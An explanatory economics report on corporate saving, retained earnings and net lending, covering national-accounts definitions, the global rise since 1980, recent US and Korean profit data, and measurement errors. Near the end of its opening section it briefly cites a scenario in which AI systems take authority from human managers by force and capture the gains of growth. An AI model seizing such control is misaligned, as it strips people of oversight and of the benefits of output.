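# Corporate Saving and Retained Earnings as a Sign That Output Is Not Reaching Households

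## What is corporate saving, and what might it say about who benefits from output?

Corporate saving is the income that companies have left in a year after paying their workers, their taxes, the interest on their debts and the dividends to their shareholders. Statistical offices estimate it for all of a country's companies together and publish it alongside household and government saving. Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2016), in *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving*, put it at nearly 15 per cent of world GDP in the 2010s, up from under 10 per cent around 1980, and calculated that it funded close to two-thirds of the world's investment.

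Whatever a company pays out as wages, taxes, interest or dividends becomes somebody else's income within the year. What it saves stays inside the company as machinery, software, a bank balance or a smaller debt. If companies kept a growing share of what they produce, a smaller share would reach households directly, and the change would appear in the statistics on corporate saving. Some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about an extreme version, in which firms run by AI keep accumulating capital and no person ever benefits from it. Whether the saving data could reveal this depends on exactly what they measure.

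### From value added to saving

The rules for measuring corporate saving come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for compiling figures such as GDP. The latest version, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts, 2025*, keeps the basic framework of the 2008 version, so the definitions below apply to data compiled under either.

The calculation of corporate saving starts from gross value added, which the United Nations' *Introduction*, the draft opening chapter of the new manual, defines as the value of output less intermediate consumption, the goods and services that a company buys from others and uses up. A bakery that sells bread for 150 and spends 50 on flour, electricity and advertising has a gross value added of 100. Adding up companies' sales instead would count the flour twice, once at the mill and again in the bread.

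Now take a whole company sector with a value added of 100. It pays 57 in wages and 3 in taxes on production, such as levies on its buildings. The 40 that remains is its gross operating surplus. Out of that it pays 5 in tax on its profits and 10 in dividends. Its interest bill comes to 0, because statisticians subtract the interest that companies receive from the interest they pay, and with banks inside the sector the two roughly cancel. What is left is saving, 25:

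value added (100) = wages (57) + taxes (8) + interest (0) + dividends (10) + saving (25)

These are invented round numbers, but the dividends and interest are in line with what Chen and colleagues found in 30 OECD countries, where dividends held steady at about 10 per cent of corporate value added and interest was close to zero. Their version of the identity also includes a few smaller items, such as rents on land and the profits that foreign subsidiaries reinvest.

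The corporate saving rate is saving divided by value added, here 25 per cent. Because wages, taxes, interest, dividends and saving always add up to value added, the rate can rise only if at least one of the other four takes a smaller share.

The identity has no line for consumption because companies do not consume in the SNA. The United Nations' *The use of income accounts*, a 2008 draft chapter of the manual, classifies a company's purchases of goods such as food and electricity as either inputs to production or pay in kind for staff. A company that saves nothing has therefore passed all its income to others, rather than spending it on itself as a household would.

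The 25 has to go somewhere. Suppose the companies spend 23 on investment, which covers buildings, equipment, software, research and additions to inventories. The other 2 is their net lending, the funds they supply to the rest of the economy:

saving (25) = investment (23) + net lending (2)

Companies add to their net lending when they make loans, but also when they leave money in the bank, buy bonds, repay debt, or buy back their own shares. Buybacks count because national accountants treat them as the reverse of a share issue, not as a dividend. When investment exceeds saving, net lending is negative, meaning the sector is borrowing. This happens easily because net lending is a small difference between two large numbers. American nonfinancial businesses were net lenders of $125 billion in 2021, but net borrowers of $341 billion in 2022 and $73 billion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve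 Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Nonfinancial Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Capital Account), Transactions*.

These figures are all gross, meaning before depreciation is subtracted, so part of the 25 only replaces worn-out machines. In the United Nations chapter's worked example, nonfinancial corporations save 182 gross but only 45 net, so three-quarters of their saving just keeps their capital from shrinking. The chapter prefers the net figure in principle but accepts the gross one in practice because depreciation is hard to measure. The difference matters for who benefits from output because, if equipment starts to wear out faster, companies must set more aside, and gross saving can rise without any company or household becoming richer.

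### A flow, a stock and a pile of cash

Saving is a flow, measured over a period such as a year. American nonfinancial corporations saved at an annual rate of about $3.2 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly $0.8 trillion in the quarter, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Gross Saving Including Foreign Earnings Retained Abroad*. Retained earnings, in a company's accounts, are a stock, the running total of past profits that it has not paid out. Cash is a different stock, and usually a much smaller one.

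The terminology adds to the confusion. The United Nations chapter mentions that people often call corporations' yearly saving their "retained earnings", and so does *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (2017), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of work by Chen and colleagues.

A small example shows how corporate saving, retained earnings and cash differ. A company starts the year with retained earnings of 200 and cash of 40. It earns a profit of 20, all in cash, and pays 10 of it as dividends, so it saves 10. Retained earnings are now 210 and cash is 50. Then it buys a machine for 30. Cash drops to 20, but retained earnings stay at 210, because the company has swapped one asset for another. If it had paid out the 30 as dividends instead, both retained earnings and cash would have fallen by 30.

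Journalists sometimes confuse retained earnings with cash. *Retained earnings are not retained cash*, a blog post (Shiota, 2022), describes an evening programme on NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, whose presenter introduced the 516 trillion yen of retained earnings at Japanese businesses as money they keep at hand. The discussion then turned to how the companies might be made to invest it, though they may have invested much of it already. Retained earnings are recorded on the balance sheet as a source of funds, while cash is one of the assets those funds can be held in, so using cash to invest does not change retained earnings. According to the Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, the retained earnings of Japan's large corporations grew by 154.1 trillion yen between 2000 and 2020, while their cash and deposits grew by 41.6 trillion.

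Companies' yearly saving also does not add up to what they are worth. The United Nations' *Summarizing, integrating and balancing the accounts* lists three sources of change in a sector's net worth: saving together with one-off capital transfers; changes in the quantity of assets for reasons other than transactions, such as destruction in a disaster; and changes in the prices of assets the sector already holds. If a company's land doubles in price, the company becomes richer but its saving does not change.

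### The hypothesis, and two ways of keeping profits

The hypothesis under test is that output which firms reinvest instead of distributing appears in the statistics as corporate saving, so a high or rising saving rate could be a sign that output is not reaching households. The first part is true by definition, but the second is questionable, and the 100-unit sector shows why.

If dividends fall to zero while production, wages and taxes stay the same, corporate saving rises from 25 to 35. The companies can then lend the extra 10, hold it as cash, or invest it.

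| | Dividends of 10 | No dividends, extra 10 lent or held as cash | No dividends, extra 10 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Taxes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Interest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividends | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Saving | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Investment | 23 | 23 | 33 |
| Net lending | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The saving rate is 35 per cent in both cases, but the cases differ for households. If the companies lend, somebody has to borrow. Suppose households keep spending the same amount after losing 10 in dividends. They then save 10 less, or take on 10 in debt, and the extra lending by companies covers exactly that amount. The economy produces the same goods and the same people consume them, so only the financial claims change.

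If the companies invest the 10, they buy more machines and buildings while total output is still 100. Unless the country imports more, somebody else must use 10 less. This is reinvested output in the strict sense, because the goods went to companies instead of consumers. Households may or may not benefit later through cheaper products or higher dividends.

Most of the well-known cases look like net lending, meaning that companies saved more than they invested. Apple invested some 20 to 30 per cent of its value added throughout the period Chen and colleagues studied, while its saving rose from about the same level in the late 1980s and 1990s to nearly 60 per cent by 2013. The excess went into a very large cash pile and, later, share buybacks. Chen and colleagues also found that corporate saving rose worldwide while the corporate sector's share of investment stayed roughly the same. In Japan,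 companies turned from net borrowers into net savers after the asset bubble burst in the 1990s, according to the IMF's *Drivers of Corporate Cash Holdings in Japan* (2023). (The IMF uses "net savings" to mean saving minus investment, not saving minus depreciation.) Tokyo Foundation figures fit this pattern, with the ordinary profits of large Japanese corporations rising by 91 per cent between 2000 and 2020 while their capital investment fell by 5 per cent.

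A company focused on its own expansion would show a different pattern. Its saving and investment would rise together, and its net lending need not change, so an analyst would have to examine both saving and investment, not just whether companies lend or borrow.

The saving rate can also stay the same while income shifts between households. If wages in the example fall from 57 to 47 and dividends rise from 10 to 20, saving is still 25, but 10 has moved from people who live on wages to people who own shares. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a similar worry. It observes that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can work, and asks what happens if AI does the work instead. Shiota points out that Japanese companies could have paid higher wages and ended up with the same retained earnings by paying smaller dividends, so anyone who thinks workers get too little should look at the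 labour share, the part of value added that goes to them.

### Who owns what the company keeps

A company's retained profit is not by itself a loss to households, because households may own the company. Under the SNA, when a family incorporates its business, it transfers the assets and liabilities to the new company and receives equity initially worth exactly the assets less the liabilities, according to the United Nations' *Non-financial corporations*. If the owners later wind the company up, they sell the assets and divide the proceeds.

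So in the zero-dividend case, shareholders have 10 less in cash and own companies with 10 more in assets. If the shares rise in price by 10, a shareholder who wants the money can sell a few and be no worse off, taxes aside. For the price to rise that much, investors have to believe that the company will do something useful with the money. The shares also have to belong to households, not to a government that never draws on them, and a worker who owns no shares gains nothing from the rise. When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders are paid last and quite often get nothing.

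For ordinary companies, then, retained earnings mostly raise the questions of when the owners get their money and who those owners are. AI complicates this by loosening the link between owning a company and running it. An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the operating and investment decisions. Under this definition, the right to the firm's profits could belong to a person, a pension fund, a state or nobody in particular.

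Human ownership makes a great difference to whether an AI-run company's profits reach people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses AI agents that act through corporations with human owners, and observes that an owner is unlikely to want the company's assets used for the AI's private goals. Such a firm could be run entirely by AI and still pay quarterly dividends. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a darker scenario, in which human managers hand authority to AI under pressure to win market share and raise profits, or AI systems take it by force. Decisions may then no longer reflect what any human wants. Growth speeds up, but the AI captures a rising share of the economy and people no longer enjoy the gains.

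## How much has corporate saving risen since 1980?

Companies run by people have been keeping more of their income for decades, so any effect of AI-run firms on saving would have to stand out from that existing rise. The fullest measurement of the rise comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the national accounts of 66 countries and the published accounts of thousands of listed companies.

### The national accounts

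For 1980, their starting year, Chen and colleagues had data for only eight countries: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. Their sample includes the United Kingdom from 1989 and China from 1992, and by 2007 it covered more than 60 countries producing over 85 per cent of world GDP.

A simple average would jump whenever a country with unusually high corporate saving entered the data. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how saving changed within each country, gave larger economies more weight, and combined the changes into one global series. They set the level of that series from all the countries available in 2013 and worked backwards, so their world figure for 1980 is an extrapolation. The trend for the early 1980s comes from only eight rich countries.

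On this measure corporate saving rose by nearly 5 percentage points of world GDP, from roughly 9 per cent in 1980 to almost 14 per cent in 2015, according to Chen and colleagues' 2017 summary of their article. The October 2016 draft ends slightly higher, at nearly 15 per cent, but shows about the same rise. Much of the increase came before the financial crisis of 2008.

Corporations produced between 59 and 62 per cent of world GDP in every year of the sample, so corporate saving grew almost entirely because companies kept more of what they produced. The corporate saving rate rose by roughly 9 percentage points. Workers' pay fell as a share of value added, while the shares going to taxes, lenders and shareholders barely changed. *Declining Labor Shares and the Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2012) had already linked wages to corporate saving.

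Household saving fell by nearly 6 points of world GDP over the same period, while government saving went up and down without a trend. Household saving also fell from about 50 per cent to 30 per cent of the value added that households themselves produce. These percentages are high because that value added excludes wages from companies and consists largely of the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves, so the fall in points of GDP is the better guide.

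Companies saved more and households saved less, and the two changes roughly cancelled. Total saving therefore stayed about the same share of world output, and so did total consumption, since the world consumes whatever it does not save. At the world level, this resembles the case in the 100-unit example where companies lend out their extra saving and households go on spending as before, rather than the case where goods go to companies instead of consumers. The totals don't show which households did the consuming, though.

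The global trend mostly reflects the largest economies, so Chen and colleagues also looked at individual countries. The corporate saving rate rose in over two-thirds of the 52 countries with at least ten years of data, including all ten of the world's largest economies. They found a rise in every region except Latin America and the Caribbean. Banks and other financial companies contributed little to the rise because they save only about a tenth as much as other corporations.

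### Inside the companies

National accounts cannot show which companies saved more, so Chen and colleagues used Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. They kept nonfinancial companies with at least ten years of usable figures. In 2013 these companies produced about $15.5 trillion of value added, some 60 per cent of the world total for nonfinancial corporations.

Companies seldom report their value added, because their accounts combine wages with bought-in goods and services. Chen and colleagues estimated the split from industry statistics. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and operating costs of 80, leaving aside depreciation and research. If bought-in goods and services make up 60 per cent of such costs in its industry and country, they count 48 as bought in and estimate its value added at 52. They could calculate saving from reported profits, interest, tax and dividends,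 so errors in the split affect only value added, the denominator of the saving rate. The resulting world saving rate closely follows the one from the national accounts.

Companies whose profits grew most also increased their saving most. For each extra dollar of gross operating surplus, a company typically saved 81 cents more and paid 14 cents more in tax. Its dividend and interest payments hardly changed.

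A rise in the overall rate can come about in two ways, and they have different implications. Companies everywhere may start to keep more, or business may shift towards industries that have always kept a lot. Economists separate the two with a within/between decomposition. Suppose an economy contains only shops, which save 10 per cent of their value added, and chipmakers, which save 30 per cent. Shops produce 80 per cent of the total, so the overall saving rate is 14 per cent. It can reach 18 per cent by several routes:

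| | Shops' share of output | Shops' saving rate | Chipmakers' share of output | Chipmakers' saving rate | Overall saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| All save more | 80% | 14% | 20% | 34% | 18% |
| Chipmakers grow | 60% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| Some of each | 70% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 18% |

The formula is:

change in overall rate = sum of (average share × change in rate) + sum of (average rate × change in share)

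The first sum is the "within" part and the second is the "between" part. Each average is the midpoint of the starting and final values. In the last row, both saving rates rise by 2 points, so the within part is 2. Ten points of output also move from shops, with an average saving rate of 11 per cent, to chipmakers, with an average of 31 per cent, so the between part is also 2.

Between 1989 and 2013 the saving rate in the company data rose by 8.7 points. Chen and colleagues attributed 7.6 of these to increases within broad industries rather than shifts between them. In the United States, output moved towards industries that save less, which lowered the saving rate. The rise therefore cannot be explained by economies moving out of manufacturing. The technology sector was not the main source of the rise either. The saving rate rose by about 2 points a decade in manufacturing and 2.4 in services,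 but fell by 3.4 points a decade in information and communications. It also fell in transport and utilities. Those three industries produced 14.5 per cent of the value added in the sample.

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with companies grouped by size and by age. Of a 12.4-point rise among companies of known age, only 0.3 points came from shifts between size groups. Comparing just the first and last years, they attributed 2.2 points to shifts between age groups, but adding up the changes year by year raises this to 4.8. Their conclusion that most of the rise came from within groups still holds, but by a smaller margin.

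The exact counts for countries and industries come from the 2016 draft. In their 2017 summary, Chen and colleagues wrote more generally that corporate saving rose in most countries and most industries, and that the rise came mainly from within industries and types of firm.

The within part can be large even if few companies changed their behaviour. If one very profitable phone maker takes customers from ten less profitable ones, the saving rate of the whole electronics industry goes up, and the formula counts the whole increase as "within". Chen and colleagues' size quartiles have the same weakness, because the top quarter of listed companies includes both giants and firms that are merely large. Dao and Maggi (2018), in *The Rise in Corporate Saving and Cash Holding in Advanced Economies*, also found rising saving across major industries, but traced it mostly to large companies and found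 it strongest in countries with persistent current account surpluses, which earn more from abroad than they spend there. Their data cover only industrialised countries over about two decades, which may explain part of the disagreement. So there is strong evidence that saving rose across industries and countries, but weaker evidence that it rose among companies of every size.

### Where profits and saving stand now

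US profits have since climbed well above anything in those data. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, puts after-tax corporate profits at 13.37 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio mostly stayed between 6 and 7 per cent from 1945 to 2003 and averaged around 11 per cent from 2010 to mid-2025. He attributes the latest jump to AI spending and the Iran war, which raised energy companies' earnings. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, gives 12.2 per cent for the same quarter, against 5.8 per cent in 2000. The two figures probably differ because they use different official definitions of profit, but the share has roughly doubled on either measure.

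The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, publishes several measures of the part of these profits that companies keep. The broadest, the *Net private saving* series on undistributed profits, reached an annual rate of $1.62 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5 per cent of GDP. A narrower one, from the *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business* series, leaves out financial companies. It also removes gains from rising inventory prices and replaces the depreciation in companies' books with an estimate of actual wear. The last row of the table uses the Federal Reserve's gross saving series from FRED.

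| US measure | Latest figure | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-tax profits | $4.42 trillion (Q3 2026) | $3.59 trillion | +23% |
| Undistributed profits, all corporations | $1.62 trillion (Q1 2026) | $1.08 trillion | +50% |
| Undistributed profits, nonfinancial, adjusted | $0.74 trillion (Q1 2026) | $0.65 trillion | +15% |
| Gross saving, nonfinancial | $3.22 trillion (Q3 2025) | $2.98 trillion | +8% |

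These figures are all annual rates. Every measure rose over its year, but by very different amounts. The adjusted nonfinancial series also fell for three quarters in a row, from $870 billion in the second quarter of 2025, while the broad series rose. Whether American companies appear to be suddenly hoarding their profits therefore depends heavily on the series chosen. The direction is clearer over a longer period. BEA's *Corporate business* series shows undistributed profits rising from $953 billion in 2021 to $1,285 billion in 2025. They have probably kept rising since the spring. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that profits from current production grew by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third.

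The $3.22 trillion of gross saving was about 10 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2025, but the adjusted undistributed profits of nonfinancial companies were only $0.86 trillion. The two series cover slightly different income, since the gross one includes earnings that companies retain abroad. Most of the gap is depreciation, though, so most American corporate saving goes to replacing worn-out capital.

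Company accounts can exaggerate the recent rise. Earnings of S&P 500 companies grew by 50 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026), partly because Amazon and Alphabet revalued their stakes in technology companies. Amazon alone added more than $50 billion for its holding in Anthropic, the AI developer. The national accounts leave out such price gains, and their measure of after-tax profits rose by 18.2 per cent over the same year.

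Since 2019, profits have grown faster than GDP in most of the American industries that Baker lists, from oil to retail, although food processing lagged slightly. The latest profit growth is much more concentrated. Phillips quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that ten companies would provide over two-thirds of the S&P 500's earnings growth in the third quarter, including over a third from the chipmakers Micron and Nvidia.

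South Korea is a more extreme case. 권 (2026), in *500대 기업 이익잉여금 1862조원…삼성·SK하이닉스가 37% 차지*, reported figures from the corporate research firm CEO Score for 347 of the country's 500 largest companies by sales. Their retained earnings totalled 1,862 trillion won at the end of September 2026. The two big Korean memory chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, held 419 trillion and 267 trillion of this. Their combined share was 37 per cent, up from about 23 per cent two years earlier.

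The total grew by 560 trillion won over those two years, and the two chipmakers accounted for 392 trillion of the increase. Retained earnings at SK hynix grew 4.5-fold. The combined retained earnings of the other 345 companies grew by about 17 per cent. Twenty-one companies in the sample had accumulated losses, the largest of which was 4.3 trillion won at LG Energy Solution, a battery maker.

Changes in retained earnings are an imperfect measure of saving. The online grocer Kurly and the airline Jeju Air went from accumulated losses to positive retained earnings without having to keep any new profit. They cancelled the losses with capital surplus, which was mostly money that shareholders had paid in.

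Profits were similarly concentrated. 권's *500대 기업 영업익 239조…'삼전닉스'가 80% 차지* (2026) reports that 324 large companies more than tripled their combined operating profit in the year to the third quarter, to 239 trillion won. Samsung and SK hynix earned about 80 per cent of it, while profits at the other 322 rose by 1.7 per cent. Most of the increase came from these two firms, which were selling memory chips in a boom, so the national total alone could wrongly suggest that Korean companies in general had begun to pile up profits.

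## How reliable are the statistics on corporate saving?

Corporate saving is calculated as a remainder, so a small percentage error in a much larger figure, such as value added or wages, becomes a large percentage error in saving. Some errors change the world total, while others only move saving between countries, or between companies and households. An error that stayed the same size would not change the trend since 1980, so errors that have grown are more worrying.

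### Depreciation

American nonfinancial corporations saved about $3.1 trillion in 2025 before depreciation and $686 billion after it, according to the June 2026 release of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*. Their saving rate was therefore 19.9 per cent or 4.4 per cent of their $15.6 trillion in value added, depending on whether depreciation is deducted.

Statisticians estimate depreciation indirectly, by assuming a working life for each kind of asset and calculating the wear from past investment. Depreciation is three and a half times as large as net saving in the American data, so a 10 per cent error in it would change net saving by $241 billion, or 35 per cent. If assets wear out sooner than statisticians assume, the published figure for net saving is too high.

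Tax returns give another estimate, and a worse one for this purpose. Governments often let companies deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, in order to encourage investment. The deductions of American nonfinancial corporations jumped from $2,010 billion in 2024 to $2,420 billion in 2025, according to a second Federal Reserve table, while the estimate of actual wear rose only from $2,274 billion to $2,414 billion. The jump most likely reflects the tax law of July 2025, which restored full first-year deductions for equipment. Profits before tax, which depend on these deductions, fell by nearly 5 per cent. The companies' net operating surplus, which uses the estimate of actual wear, rose by 2.5 per cent. (Deductions can also fall below actual wear, as in 2024, once companies have used them up on older equipment.)

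Gross saving avoids this problem because statisticians add back the depreciation that companies subtracted from their profits. Faster wear can raise the gross saving rate by itself, but it has had little effect in the United States recently. Depreciation was 15.3 per cent of nonfinancial corporations' value added in 2018 and 15.5 per cent in 2025. Over those years their net saving grew by 22 per cent in dollars, but their value added grew by 51 per cent, so net saving fell from 5.4 to 4.4 per cent of value added and gross saving from 20.7 to 19.9 per cent.

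### Research and data as investment

Until the 2008 version of the SNA, national accountants treated research as an input that companies used up, like electricity. Since then they have counted it as investment. Suppose 5 units of the value added in the 100-unit sector are research. Under the old rule, value added would be 95 and saving 20, a saving rate of 21 per cent. Under the new one, value added is 100 and saving 25, a rate of 25 per cent. Investment also rises by 5, so net lending stays at 2.

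The new rule, which counts research spending as investment, raises the level of corporate saving and steepens the trend wherever companies devote a growing share of their output to research. Statistical offices generally revised earlier years when they switched, so the rule need not produce a sudden jump. Comparisons can mislead when they set an old table beside a new one, or national accounts beside company accounts, which usually treat research as an ordinary expense. To make company accounts comparable with national accounts, Chen and colleagues added research spending back to each company's operating surplus and counted it as investment.

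Research and software also make depreciation harder to estimate, because there are few resale prices for half-used patents and programs. American nonfinancial corporations held $2.7 trillion of intellectual property products, mostly software and research, at the end of 2018 and $4.6 trillion at the end of 2025, a rise of 72 per cent. Over the same period, the value of their equipment rose by 40 per cent and that of their real estate by 24 per cent.

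The 2025 version of the SNA still counts research as investment and now counts data too. When a company spends 10 on collecting and organising data that it will use for years, its value added, gross saving and investment will all be 10 higher than under the 2008 rules. The new version explicitly classes AI systems as software. It also treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, which will lower the net saving of whoever owns the oil or minerals but not their gross saving. Countries will adopt the standard over several years, and the American figures here predate it.

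### Inflation

When prices rise, lenders charge more interest to make up for the falling value of the money they will get back. That extra interest is in effect an early repayment of the loan, but national accountants record all of it as a cost to the borrower. Inflation therefore makes an indebted company appear to save less than it does.

The effect can be large for nonfinancial companies. According to the Federal Reserve, American nonfinancial companies owed about $13.7 trillion in bonds and loans at the end of 2024 and held about $4.4 trillion in deposits, money market funds, bonds and loans. Inflation of 3 per cent would reduce the real value of the $9.3 trillion difference by about $280 billion in a year, or two-fifths of their net saving in 2025.

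High inflation around 1980 would thus have held down recorded saving, and the later fall in inflation would have exaggerated the rise in saving. The bias is probably much smaller in the world series that Chen and colleagues compiled, because that series includes banks, which lose from inflation what indebted manufacturers gain. The corporate sector as a whole pays almost no net interest, which suggests that its debts and loans roughly match.

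Inflation also affects profits on inventories, in the opposite direction. If a shop buys goods for 80 and sells them for 100, its accounts may show a profit of 20. But if replacing the goods now costs 90, the shop needs half of that profit to restock. National accountants remove gains that come from rising inventory prices, but the retained earnings in companies' own books can still include them. For American nonfinancial corporations, the Federal Reserve puts the correction at $57 billion in 2025 and at an annual rate of $169 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

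### Foreign owners

A company's retained profits can count as saving in a country other than the one where it earned them. If a foreign investor holds at least 10 per cent of the votes, statisticians treat that investor's share of the retained profits as if the company had paid it out and the investor had immediately reinvested it. When a German carmaker's wholly owned American subsidiary earns 100 and keeps it all, the 100 counts as German saving.

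In 2024 this rule added $261 billion to the income of American nonfinancial corporations for profits that their foreign subsidiaries kept, and subtracted $177 billion for profits that foreign-owned companies kept in the United States. The net addition of $84 billion was about 13 per cent of the sector's net saving.

After a tax law removed the extra charge on bringing foreign profits home, American companies received $947 billion in dividends from their foreign subsidiaries in 2018, compared with $379 billion in 2019. The subsidiaries paid out more than they earned in 2018, so their retained profits for the year were minus $223 billion. In the statistics, this negative figure offset the dividends paid out of old profits, so moving those profits from a subsidiary's bank account to its parent's did not count as new saving.

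Small foreign shareholders are treated differently from those who own 10 per cent or more of a company. If investors abroad own all the shares of an American company, each with less than 10 per cent, and the company keeps 100 of profit, all 100 counts as American corporate saving, although no American owns any of it. This raises recorded saving in countries whose companies attract many small foreign investors. It does not change the world total, but it complicates working out whether a particular country's households own what its companies keep.

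### Profit shifting

Multinational companies can also choose, within limits, where their profits appear. Chen and colleagues describe two ways an American company can shift profit to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. It can have the subsidiary make a product and then buy it at a high price, so that most of the profit arises abroad. It can also charge the subsidiary too little for something it supplies, such as the use of a patent.

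Either way, value added moves to the low-tax country but saving does not, because the subsidiary's retained profits count as the parent's saving. The table shows what happens if a company moves 10 of profit from its home country to a tax haven, ignoring the tax it avoids.

| | Value added before | Value added after | Saving, before and after | Saving rate before | Saving rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
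| Home country | 100 | 90 | 20 | 20% | 22% |
| Tax haven | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20% | 17% |
| Both together | 150 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 20% |

When companies shift profits to a tax haven, the saving rate rises in their home country and falls in the haven, and the changes cancel out. Chen and colleagues concluded that profit shifting is unlikely to explain the worldwide rise in corporate saving, though it can distort a single country's figures.

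Profit shifting cancels out in the world total only if the data include the tax havens. Chen and colleagues had less than ten years of data for Bermuda, Luxembourg and Switzerland, where American companies record unusually large profits. They acknowledged that their sample might therefore lean towards the countries where companies have their headquarters, which would make their world saving rate rise too fast. But they pointed out that saving rates also rose strongly in Ireland and the Netherlands, for which they had long series. Profit shifting alone would have lowered the rates there, so this is decent evidence of a wider cause, although some multinationals have moved their legal headquarters to Ireland and taken their saving with them.

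Company accounts give a better check. A consolidated account combines a parent with all its subsidiaries, so profits that move between them don't change the total. Chen and colleagues found that company accounts closely match national accounts, which would be unlikely if shifting profits between countries had produced most of the rise in corporate saving.

Tax avoided by shifting profits does not cancel out across countries. If a company cuts its tax bill by 2 this way and keeps the money, corporate saving worldwide is 2 higher and government revenue is 2 lower, which is a real change in who receives the income.

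### Companies that used to be households

Whether saving counts as corporate or household saving depends partly on a business's legal form. Under the SNA, a corporation is a profit-seeking producer that is legally separate from its owners and limits their liability. When a plumber trades under her own name, anything her business saves is household saving. If she incorporates because her country taxes company profits more lightly than personal income, her retained profits become corporate saving, even though she does the same work.

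When owners incorporate their businesses for tax reasons, corporate saving rises and household saving falls by the same amount, which resembles the worldwide pattern since 1980. But widespread incorporation would also have raised the corporate share of world GDP, which barely changed. Incorporation by a smaller number of unusually profitable businesses could still have raised the corporate saving rate without changing that share much. In the United States after 1986, tax changes instead encouraged owners to use partnerships, which are outside the corporate sector.

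Countries also define sector boundaries differently. BEA (2015) noted that its boundaries differ from the SNA's, which makes comparisons harder even where GDP is unaffected. The Federal Reserve puts unincorporated businesses in a separate sector, while the SNA counts them with households, according to the Federal Reserve's *Release Highlights*.

### Did American companies lend or borrow in 2025?

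All these errors affect net lending, which statisticians can measure in two ways. In the capital account, they subtract investment from saving. In the financial account, they add up the deposits, loans, shares and other claims that companies acquired, then subtract the debts and shares the companies issued. With perfect records, the two methods would give the same result.

They disagreed about American nonfinancial corporations in 2025. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Capital Account)* showed net lending of $263 billion for the year in June 2026. The four quarters in FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Financial Account), Transactions* add up to net borrowing of $99 billion. (The $73 billion of net borrowing in the report's opening section is for a wider group that includes unincorporated businesses.) The quarterly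 figures, with the capital-account ones also from FRED, had opposite signs in three quarters out of four:

| Net lending, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital account | −262 | +127 | +150 | +248 | +263 |
| Financial account | +56 | −153 | −222 | +220 | −99 |

The $362 billion gap has two parts. The larger, about $230 billion, comes from how GDP is measured. Statisticians calculate GDP once by adding up spending and again by adding up incomes, and in 2025 the spending total was $230 billion higher, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy (Calculated from Components) (IMA), Transactions*. The +$263 billion figure in effect assumes that nonfinancial corporations kept all the missing income as profit. But the missing income might be wages, or the spending total might be too high. Without that assumption, FRED gives +$33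 billion, which matches saving minus investment in the Federal Reserve's main table.

The other $132 billion is the difference between +$33 billion and the financial account's figure of −$99 billion. In the financial account, companies acquired $1,396 billion of financial assets and took on $1,495 billion of liabilities, which include shares issued minus buybacks. The Federal Reserve attributes the difference between the accounts to differing source data, the timing of transactions and other statistical problems. Some of the financial entries are also vaguely defined. Companies' "miscellaneous" financial assets, for example, grew by $2,228 billion in 2022, shrank by $160 billion in 2024 and grew by $345 billion in 2025.

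Companies saved about $3,100 billion and invested $3,064 billion, so overstating saving by a little over 1 per cent would make the sector look like a net lender when it was actually a net borrower.

Each version of net lending also implies a different level of saving, if the figure for investment is right:

| Assumption | Net lending ($ billion) | Gross saving ($ billion) | Gross saving rate | Net saving ($ billion) | Net saving rate |
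|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The financial account is right | −99 | 2,968 | 19.0% | 554 | 3.5% |
| Saving as published | +33 | 3,100 | 19.9% | 686 | 4.4% |
| Missing GDP income is corporate profit | +263 | 3,330 | 21.0% | 916 | 5.8% |

The last row adds the missing income to value added as well. The gross saving rate varies by 2 points, which is small compared with the 9-point worldwide rise since 1980. The net rate varies by more than half of its published value, so small movements in American net saving are weak evidence.

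Averaging over several years only partly reconciles the capital and financial accounts. They gave opposite signs for net lending in five of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, using the annual capital-account series from FRED with the June figure for 2025. Over the decade, net lending averaged about $153 billion a year in the capital account and $36 billion in the financial account. Both averages are positive, but a gap that persists for ten years cannot be mostly due to timing.

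Errors in the corporate figures also affect the household figures. According to its Release Highlights, the Federal Reserve estimates much of the household sector's finances by subtracting what other sectors hold from totals. If it misses some bonds that a company owns, it may credit them to households. The American financial accounts are therefore not independent evidence that money missing from companies' records reached households.

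### Later revisions

The capital-account figure of +$263 billion had been +$272 billion in March. The financial account changed more. By September 2026, net borrowing for 2025 had shrunk from $99 billion to $45 billion in FRED's annual series. The gap between the accounts fell from $132 billion to $78 billion in FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Statistical Discrepancy (IMA), Transactions*, which implies that the +$33 billion figure did not change. The two accounts still had opposite signs.

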